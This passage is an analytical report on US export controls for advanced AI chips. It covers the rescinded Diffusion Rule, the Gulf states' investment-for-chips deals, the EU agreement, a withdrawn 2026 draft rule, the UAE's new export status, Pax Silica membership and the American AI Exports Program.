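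The argument works only if buyers have a Chinese chip to switch to. In early 2025 Swissinfo judged that no other country came close to producing the latest generation of AI chips. A Polish data center limited to 50,000 H100s would therefore have had trouble finding equivalent chips in China that year. The danger was greater over a decade, because a government that expects to depend on annual American decisions has a reason to support other suppliers early, even inferior ones. Those suppliers need not be Chinese. India's IT minister spoke of developing Indian accelerators by 2029, which could be a response to US attempts at control, according to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025).

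The rule's defenders were also thinking about China, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Ynet's *Israeli companies to suffer under new US restrictions on semiconductor sales* quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, as saying the rule would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It argued that a license requirement limited to countries already under suspicion would miss such purchases. This is a good argument for monitoring sales everywhere, but a weaker one for limiting how many chips a Polish university or an Indian bank can buy, since a quota does not identify the buyer.

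Smith used this distinction in his proposal. He wanted Washington to abolish the second tier and the quantity caps but keep the security standards and the restrictions on how buyers used AI. Microsoft had an interest in selling more cloud services abroad, and it could meet demanding security standards more easily than smaller competitors could.

### The announcement of May 2025

On May 7, 2025, a Commerce Department spokeswoman said that a "much simpler rule" would replace Biden's, according to Yudilevich in *Chaos in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies*. Six days later, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

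BIS gave two main reasons for dropping the rule. It said the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and Oracle had raised the first objection, and Poland had raised the second. BIS gave no estimate of lost sales or compliance costs, and it did not say that the rule would have failed to prevent diversion.

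BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, at some point, a replacement rule. Kessler said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name them or explain how a country could become trusted. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that the announcement gave no timeline for the replacement and did not describe its intended content.

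On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, naming Huawei's Ascend line. BIS had accepted the companies' argument that strict limits might drive customers to Chinese suppliers, but it was also trying to make those suppliers riskier to use.

In practice, most of the excluded partners returned to the terms of 2023. A Polish, Swiss, Israeli, Indian or Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could buy chips without a license. Legally, the rule remained in place until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, 18 months later. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts were still valid. BIS kept the exception for companies that build products containing the chips.

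The EU's access to American AI chips later came with conditions. SCMP's *EU curb AI chip flows China part US trade deal* reports that, in an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of the chips and adopt US security standards to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". This time Washington dealt with the EU as a whole.

### Which objections apply to any tiered system?

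Any system with a top group will leave out some country that thinks it belongs there. When the groups are supposed to measure trust, that country is likely to feel insulted. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, complained that his country was not among those "the most trusted by the United States", in a translation published by Small Wars Journal. A lower rank can also be useful if the country knows what to fix. Israel's economy ministry started talking about new laws within a day of the announcement. Poland had no similar fix to work on because nobody had told it what was wrong. That was a fault of this rule, although officials running another tiered system might also hesitate to tell an ally in public that its customs service is weak.

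BIS could have avoided splitting the EU by putting all 27 members in one group, though this would have meant trusting the weakest national enforcement among them. The added risk is smaller than it sounds, because a truck can carry servers from Germany to Slovakia without a customs check, so even under the Diffusion Rule much depended on the German buyer keeping its promise not to resell them. BIS also chose to give every middle-group country the same quota, so Malta, with about half a million people, got the same allocation as India, with 1.4 billion.

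Any license requirement causes paperwork and delay, including one that officials handle through separate negotiations. The Diffusion Rule made both worse by extending the requirement worldwide and adding exceptions, quotas and two kinds of validated end user.

The warning about Chinese suppliers applies to tiers only to the extent that they restrict supply or make it uncertain. A tiered system with generous limits might reassure buyers. A country that has to renegotiate every large order has at least as much reason to look for another supplier as one subject to tiers.

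## What did the Gulf states give in return for chips, and could their deals become a general rule?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offered to invest heavily in the United States and promised to protect American chips. The UAE also agreed to set aside computing power in a planned data-center campus for American cloud companies. In exchange, the Trump administration agreed in principle to let both countries buy very large numbers of advanced chips. The Commerce Department drafted a rule in March 2026 that would have extended this approach worldwide, but withdrew it eight days after Reuters described it.

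Both countries had needed licenses for advanced chips since November 2023 because of concerns about China. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, both had deep ties to Chinese technology firms, and US officials feared that chips would end up in China directly or through third parties. The restrictions halted or delayed the Gulf states' flagship projects, while Chinese companies offered them AI platforms with few or no limits on use.

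### The UAE's offer

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for cooperation on AI and a campus of data centers that could draw a total of 5 gigawatts of power. The National (2025) quoted a post in which Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips.

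G42, the Emirati AI company that had earlier spent months negotiating for Nvidia chips, would build the campus and operate it with American partners, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", hyperscalers being the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centers and sell cloud services from them throughout the region.

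The governments did not announce the number of chips. Press reports summarized by EnterpriseAM put it at up to 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year through 2027, with one-fifth for G42. American companies building in the UAE would presumably get most of the rest. If G42's 100,000 chips a year were GB300s, each year's supply would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s, measured in TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company install a total of only 320,000 H100s in the UAE by the end of 2027. These figures support the claim in Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* that the deal gave G42 vastly more computing power than the rule allowed.

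The UAE offered two kinds of investment. The larger was a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in everything from AI to energy and manufacturing. Fortune (2025) called this an outsized sum for a country with an annual GDP of roughly $540 billion. The UAE made the pledge in March 2025, two months before the chip framework, and the pledge covered much more than chips, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as the price of chip access.

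The other commitment was specific to AI. The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit. If the UAE completes the 5-gigawatt campus, it will have to support at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. It could do this fairly cheaply if a loan to an American developer counts as financing the whole project, and more cheaply still if the developer would have built the data center anyway.

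It is hard to tell how much of the investment is new. The same fact sheet valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. Just over a year after the fact sheet, BIS put it at more than $1 trillion in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The investment can hardly have grown thirtyfold. The second figure probably counts more kinds of asset, since foreign direct investment normally means stakes large enough to influence a company, and Emirati state funds also own many smaller ones. Without a consistent starting figure, outsiders can't measure progress toward $1.4 trillion.

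The investments should also benefit the UAE, because an Emirati fund that finances a data center in Texas gets an asset it expects to make money. Emirati officials wanted such deals to be easier, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) records that the two governments would work to make the process more efficient for Emirati investment funds.

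### Saudi Arabia's offer

Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion of investment in the United States when Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025. In November, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion on a visit to Washington, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. They also agreed on defense, nuclear energy and critical minerals, and Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on those agreements says the AI memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The fact sheet does not assign any part of the investment to chips, or mention a promise like the UAE's to match each data center at home with one in the United States.

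The Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In May 2025 it first planned up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Six months later it announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or other AI technologies, some of them in the United States.

American companies may use much of this capacity too, though no published quota requires it. In October 2026, Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of these megawatts would serve an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) says the customer's part still depended on a final agreement. Humain did not say whether the new chips counted toward its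 earlier targets.

### Announced, licensed and delivered

The two countries' plans involved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the licenses Commerce made public covered far fewer. On November 19, 2025, the department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| First investment pledge | March 2025 | May 13, 2025 |
| AI agreement with Washington | May 15, 2025 | November 2025 |
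| Chips under discussion | Up to 500,000 a year, according to press reports | Up to 600,000 over three years, including some in the United States |
| License for the national AI company | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 |
| Size of that license | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| First chips | Announced on May 8, 2026 | December 2025 |

G42's license covered 35 percent of the chips it had reportedly expected to receive each year. Those chips would also use less than 2 percent of the campus's 5 gigawatts. Humain plans to install about 6,000 chips of the same generation in 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts each, and at that rate G42's 35,000 chips would need about 82 megawatts.

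American companies got licenses for the UAE before G42 did. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Commerce had approved the first exports under the deal, and The National (2025) noted that none were for G42. Commerce did not disclose the quantity. In November, Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, which Fortune reported as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment by the company. Ordinary licensing, though slow, had therefore put a sizable cluster in the country before the new framework delivered anything to G42.

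G42 received its license 188 days after the framework. Another 170 days passed before Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, announced that the first batch of chips had arrived, making the total wait almost a year. He was speaking at an Atlantic Council event, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He linked the chips to the November approval and said that more were on the way, but gave no quantity. Saudi Arabia waited about as long for a license but much less time for delivery. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) dates Humain's first chips to December 2025, about seven months after the first announcements.

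The delay came partly from unfinished terms. BIS was still discussing the security and reporting requirements with the companies when Commerce announced the two licenses, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, may also have slowed deliveries to the UAE.

The delay makes the comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule less one-sided. In TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. Under the old rule, an approved company in the UAE could have had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 170,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when G42's first chips arrived. By then, the negotiated deal had licensed no more for G42 than the published ceiling would have allowed. But G42 would first have had to qualify as a validated end user, which might have taken just as long and needed much the same diplomacy.

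Saudi Arabia gained a second American supplier in AMD, whose chips in Humain's data centers were serving customers in the kingdom and abroad by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Al Otaiba said in May that the first 200 megawatts of the UAE campus would come online "very soon". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* later gave a higher figure of 500 megawatts during 2026.

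### The security conditions

The framework committed the UAE to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States and to take strong measures against diversion. The two governments would also work on know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who is renting its chips. These checks are meant to catch remote access by Chinese companies. Commerce described the November 2025 license conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", so another government could not look them up and offer the same.

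More is publicly known about a system that G42 adopted voluntarily. The company is piloting what it calls a common operating picture, which uses cryptography to track the work done on its clusters and lets US officials check in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised G42 for agreeing to it and, according to the embassy's account, called it "a voluntary framework". If the system works as described, it would address remote use better than an occasional inspection could. But because it is voluntary, G42 could presumably stop sharing the information without breaching a license.

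G42 had already accepted security standards in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The Trump administration's deal therefore built on work done during the Biden years, and a country starting from nothing would have to do that work first.

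### The European Union's deal

The European Union made a different bargain in its August 2025 trade statement with the United States, which combined $40 billion of chip purchases with a promise to adopt American security standards. The United States would try to facilitate the exports once those standards were in place.

$40 billion would buy 1.6 million H100s at about $25,000 each, the price CSIS used in its estimate for the Diffusion Rule's quotas. That is 13 times the capacity that RAND counted across Europe at the start of 2026. The real number of chips would be lower, because buyers would choose newer and more expensive ones.

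The EU's promise to buy chips was itself a concession to Washington. European buyers did not need licenses at the time, because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule three months earlier, so the EU was not bargaining to escape an existing restriction. It wanted a ceiling on American tariffs from the wider deal, and its offer included chip purchases, energy purchases and an expectation that European companies would invest another $600 billion in the United States. The Gulf states, by contrast, offered investment partly to get chips that they could not otherwise buy.

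The EU also has no clear way to guarantee the purchases. The European Commission can put public money into some large data centers, but it cannot order private cloud companies to buy from Nvidia or AMD. The Emirati and Saudi governments have much more control over their buyers and investors, through state funds and companies close to their ruling families.

The security commitment would be easier to extend to other countries because, unlike a trillion-dollar investment pledge, it does not depend on a government's wealth, and one set of standards could apply to all 27 EU members. The statement did not specify the standards, set a deadline for the EU to adopt them, or guarantee European buyers a certain number of chips.

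### The draft rule of March 2026

Some analysts saw the Gulf licenses as a model. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argued that they set a regulatory precedent for dealing with other countries. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, was more cautious and recommended formal oversight and a "coherent, principled, and scalable international framework" in place of individual deals.

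Commerce was already working on a general rule. On March 5, 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the administration was discussing a draft regulation. Commerce confirmed on X that there were internal discussions about "formalizing" the approach of its Middle East agreements. It promised not to repeat the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

Under the draft, companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions became stricter as the number of chips grew:

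| Chips | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Simplified review, with an exemption for some buyers |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| More than 200,000, owned by one company in one country | Security commitments and matching investment in American AI infrastructure by the host government |

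A small order would have been exempt from licensing only if the seller monitored the chips after delivery and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked to other chips in a cluster. These conditions would have made it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small orders, which the old small-order exception had tried to prevent with an annual limit for each buyer. They might also have made the exemption useless to a university that wanted to link 500 new chips to 1,000 old ones.

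For orders above the smallest size, companies would have needed clearance from Commerce before applying for a license. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* lists disclosure of their business activities among the possible conditions.

The reports differ on the conditions for the largest orders. Reuters described investment in US data centers or security guarantees as possibilities, whereas Bloomberg reported that the draft would require both, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that only allied countries could host clusters of this size and that the draft set no ratio for the matching investment.

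### Sorting by size instead of alliance

The reported tiers for orders below 200,000 chips depended on the size of the order, not on whether the buyer's country was an ally. The old rule was based on the idea that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo would have stayed under their existing controls.

Suppose two companies, one German and one Malaysian, each want computing power equal to 120,000 H100s. Measured in TPP, that is about 32,000 GB300s, the chip Bloomberg used to report the thresholds. Under the Diffusion Rule, the German company would only have had to sign a certification, while the Malaysian one would have needed validated status and had to wait until early 2026. The March draft would have removed the German company's exemption and the quota on the Malaysian company, and required both to have a license as well as assurances from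 their governments.

The Diffusion Rule divided the EU's single market by publishing a ranking that placed Poland below Germany. The draft would have ended that division, and both countries would have faced the same conditions for an AI gigafactory with 100,000 chips. But they would have become equal largely because Germany faced new restrictions. Poland would also have been worse off than under the rules BIS was actually enforcing in March 2026, when a Polish company without a Chinese parent needed no license.

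It is reasonable to demand better protection for larger clusters, because a cluster of 200,000 GB300s can train much more powerful models than one of 1,000, whoever owns it. Size is a poorer guide to the risk of diversion. A smuggler might prefer to buy 800 chips through a small, unknown company, while a well-known cloud provider with 150,000 has a large business to lose if it breaks the rules. The monitoring and anti-clustering software were meant to deal with small orders, but their value would have depended on how hard they were to disable.

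At the top of the scale, alliance mattered again, and the host also had to match the investment. The UAE had agreed to roughly this, at a ratio of at least one to one. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's plan, 200,000 GB300s need about 470 megawatts, so a host government on the same terms would have had to finance another 470 megawatts in the United States. Abu Dhabi has sovereign wealth funds looking for such investments, but Portugal and Poland do not have funds on that scale, and their taxpayers might reasonably ask why a data center at home requires them to pay for one in Texas. Because the draft set no ratio, these governments could not have worked out the cost before negotiating.

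Few projects would have reached that level in 2026. TrendForce gives the example of Nscale, a British company planning to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips at four sites in the United States and Europe. Because the threshold counted chips by company and country, a project spread out like this would probably have stayed below it. Many more buyers would have needed government assurances, and the draft gave Washington a chance to negotiate with each of those governments.

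### The objections and the withdrawal

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration national security official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the license requirements were too broad because they applied globally, which raised the concern that the administration meant to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

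The matching-investment condition supports Khan's suspicion, because financing a data center in Ohio would not make chips in Germany harder to steal. Inspections and assurances about customers do bear on security. The problem was that the draft put security and investment demands into the same approval process, so an ally refused a license would have had trouble telling whether its security or its investment offer had fallen short.

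The White House objected for a different reason. A senior official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" or the administration's wish to export American AI. An industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". Another administration official described it as a very early set of ideas, but it appears to have been further along than that. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, the draft was 129 pages long and BIS's sixth version, and Commerce had sent it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates reviews of new regulations. Lutnick has to sign a draft before Commerce can send it there.

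The White House official disliked the resemblance to Biden's worldwide licensing system, but was not necessarily objecting to bargaining. Axios concluded that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over how many chips each received. A president can negotiate with the UAE or Saudi Arabia without requiring every buyer in Japan to apply for a license.

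On March 13, the budget office's website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the rule. The notice gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an administration official said discussions of the proposal had been preliminary.

### The UAE gets a rule of its own

Four months later, BIS published a rule for the UAE alone. From July 10, 2026, it moved the country out of D:4, the missile-technology group, and into A:5, the group of close allies and partners. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE became the only A:5 member outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which countries coordinate their controls on sensitive goods.

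Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the UAE but exempted a list of named buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

G42 can now buy any number of chips without a license. An Emirati hospital still needs a license to buy 100. So does a state-owned company, because the government's exemption does not cover the corporations it owns. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI.

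Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary license applications, have no stated role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration over licenses for companies such as G42. Those licenses had been contentious because G42 might serve Chinese customers.

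G42 and Core42 are on the list only until April 6, 2027. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the rule as ending their exemption automatically on that date unless they become US companies first. Leber and colleagues note that Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. That would be a larger concession than any investment pledge, since it would bring the UAE's main AI company under closer US oversight.

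Otherwise, the UAE seems to have offered little that was new. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change mainly by the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Leber and colleagues found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

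They also point out that the United States gave up some of the protection it had negotiated, because G42 no longer needs the licenses that imposed security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on remote access from China. Exporters still need a license to supply a UAE company with a Chinese parent, or if they know that the chips will train a model for Chinese military intelligence. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. But a ban on known military use is much narrower than a condition that lets officials decide who may rent the chips.

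Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, saw a conflict of interest. She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Her claim does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, for which BIS had given military and commercial reasons. Still, a list of named companies leaves more room for that suspicion than a general standard would, because BIS did not publish an assessment showing how G42 qualified for the list.

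Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek similar treatment. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia was still outside A:5, despite having pledged almost $1 trillion and signed its own AI memorandum. Saudi Arabia can see from the UAE's rule what status it might ask for, but not how much investment or wartime help would be enough to get it.

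## Does joining a US technology partnership bring access to chips?

Joining a US technology partnership does not in itself give a country the right to buy AI chips. The State Department leads the largest partnership, Pax Silica, but BIS decides which exports need a license. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement on Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica. Members may still gain money, contacts and goodwill, which could help them get chips indirectly.

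### What the members of Pax Silica promised

Pax Silica is meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the European Union on June 25, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

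In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the governments say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from raw materials and chips to finished AI models and applications. This commits them only to try. The text does not define a trusted partner or say that signing makes a country one. It also gives no quantities or deadlines and does not mention licenses.

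The members' duties are just as loose. They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology, and they intend to act together against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". A member with weak controls on reselling chips does not have to strengthen them. The UAE's own agreement with Washington was more specific about security rules.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the promise of access as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, and notes that no licensing requirements had yet been attached to the promise. The tone has changed, but the declaration has no equivalent to the Diffusion Rule's procedure, which offered a Japanese buyer license-free chips in return for a signed certification.

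### Members that need licenses and outsiders that don't

Pax Silica membership did not determine whether a country faced license requirements under the rules in force in October 2026, just before BIS changed them. The table assumes a buyer that has no Chinese parent company and wants chips in the top controlled category.

| Country | Pax Silica | License needed in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Founding signatory | No |
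| Singapore | Founding signatory | No, but BIS added a requirement in November |
| United Arab Emirates | Signatory | Yes, except for buyers named by BIS |
| Qatar | Signatory | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Signatory | Yes |
| New Zealand | Not a signatory | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a signatory | Yes |

The older country groups explain these differences much better. Japan and New Zealand are in A:5, the group for close allies, while Qatar and Saudi Arabia are in D:4 and Kazakhstan is in D:1. Signing the declaration did not move any of them to another group.

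BIS gave the UAE a new status in July 2026, and the UAE's membership in Pax Silica may have helped. But Qatar was also a member, and BIS gave it no similar treatment. BIS's stated reasons for the change were mainly military. The United States was also dealing with the UAE separately. Two weeks before the change, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said the United States was working closely with the UAE in an "AI Acceleration Partnership", The National (2026) reported.

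Membership could still help when officials have discretion. The State Department helps review license applications, so a government that has worked well with Helberg's office might find a more sympathetic reviewer there. An applicant can't count on this, because reviewers from Defense or Energy may disagree and BIS has published no rule giving weight to membership.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

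American officials often use the phrase "trusted partners" as if its meaning were settled. In June 2026 a senior US diplomat said advanced semiconductors and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part in Pax Silica only as an observer.

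In an analysis for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, Christopher Cytera found the criteria for participation unclear and the commitments vague. When he wrote, Germany, France and Italy had no seats of their own, although all three have important chip industries. He concluded that Washington cared more about political alignment than industrial strength. He wanted clear rules on who qualifies and why, defined responsibilities for partners, and specific joint projects.

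Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have since signed, which weakens Cytera's examples but not his main complaint that countries wanting to join have no published criteria to work toward. The wider membership also makes the criteria harder to infer, since Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need, while Singapore and Israel, as Cytera notes, are AI leaders without a major chokepoint in the supply chain.

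One possible condition appeared in August 2026, when Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate "AI Opportunity Statement". Under the draft, they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the letter's description of membership as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

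This condition is easy to understand, but it measures loyalty more than security. A country could stay out of China's framework and still fail to catch smuggled servers at customs.

It is also unclear how much a country would lose by refusing. Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reports that the penalty would be exclusion from the coalition. According to Stanciuc, members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, which an excluded country would presumably lose. The country's place in the export-control country groups would stay the same unless BIS changed it separately. For Kazakhstan, whose buyers needed licenses before and after it joined, expulsion would not create a new license requirement. A government might reasonably fear that BIS would act next, and that fear could put more pressure on it than the penalty stated in the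 letter.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members signed a second text on November 15, 2026, at a Pax Silica retreat in San Francisco. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Neither the EU nor any EU country signed, although the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The signatories agreed on a common way to identify what they need to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories. Sensitive technologies are goods, software and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if stolen or illicitly transferred. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. AI accelerators fit the first category well, because the US government has controlled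 them since 2022 for much the same reasons.

The governments proposed five working groups:

- Policies that favor innovation
- Adoption of advanced AI across the economy
- Cooperation on supply chains
- Safe harbors and hubs for supply-chain security
- Security and resilience

Israel presented the agreement as a move toward practical cooperation. Erez Askal, who heads the AI directorate in the prime minister's office, called it "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The phrase means countries protect their technology together and depend less on outside suppliers. That still leaves open whether the United States will supply chips to a country without its own advanced chip industry.

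The declaration focuses more on protecting technology than on sharing it. Its signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control", though they also affirmed the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technology. They imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and they removed none either. The security group could eventually write common standards for data centers, which BIS could then accept as grounds for an exemption. Political membership would then bring a legal benefit, but BIS has not promised to do this.

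Other benefits mostly concern minerals, factories and shipping. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The full amount would buy about 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, though the department does not plan to spend it that way. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

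The department also proposed up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama. Qualifying shipments would clear customs faster. This could save a chip buyer some days at a port, but it would not replace any export license required before the chips ship.

### Allies and clients

*Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, helps explain what membership is worth without legal benefits. It divides the countries in the American technology system into allies and clients. Allies help build the system and become tied to it through technology, finance and security. Clients can still buy chips and services, but on terms Washington sets. The institute expects the difference to matter most in a crisis, when allies would get priority.

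This is a prediction about how American officials would behave, since the institute itself describes the declaration as non-binding and says it creates no new instruments. The declaration does not put allies ahead of other foreign buyers in a shortage. The supply condition in BIS's rule on H200 sales to China protects American buyers, not allied ones. Nvidia could serve allied customers first, but it might equally favor whoever ordered earliest or paid most.

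Recent sales do not fit neatly into the two classes. Saudi Arabia would be a client because it has not signed the declaration, yet its company Humain obtained a license for 35,000 GB300s before Pax Silica began. The GB300 was a frontier chip at the time, so the license does not fit Elcano's summary of the American message as "markets for all, the frontier for allies". The UAE counts as an ally on Elcano's list but bargained for its chips as a client would. Singapore helped found the group and still lost its license-free status.

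The institute's argument is more persuasive about influence over time. Once a country refines minerals, makes chip equipment or finances factories for the group, cutting it off would hurt the group. The Netherlands would have this leverage through ASML with or without a declaration. Elcano also thinks outsiders face a limited risk of new restrictions, because large American technology firms want to keep selling to them and have considerable political influence.

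### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department runs the program, in which groups of companies apply to sell complete AI systems abroad with government support. By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications.

Under the executive order, a consortium has to propose a package containing all of the following:

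- AI chips, servers, data-center storage, cloud services and networking
- Systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- Security measures for the models and systems
- Applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

It must also name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. If Commerce selects the package as a priority, the companies can seek loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. The program also offers faster review of export licenses.

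Faster review could be valuable to a company like G42, which waited six months for its license. It would not help a buyer in Japan that needs no license. A consortium still has to comply with US export controls, and officials apply the same standard in a faster review and can still refuse a license.

Suppose a consortium wants to build a data center with 10,000 chips in Qatar. A federal loan might make the project affordable, and priority status might lead officials to decide the license application in weeks. But if they refuse the license, the consortium cannot use the loan to buy chips for the site. The Qatari government cannot apply to the program itself, because the executive order invites applications from industry-led consortia. It can only encourage American companies to choose Qatar and then support their application.

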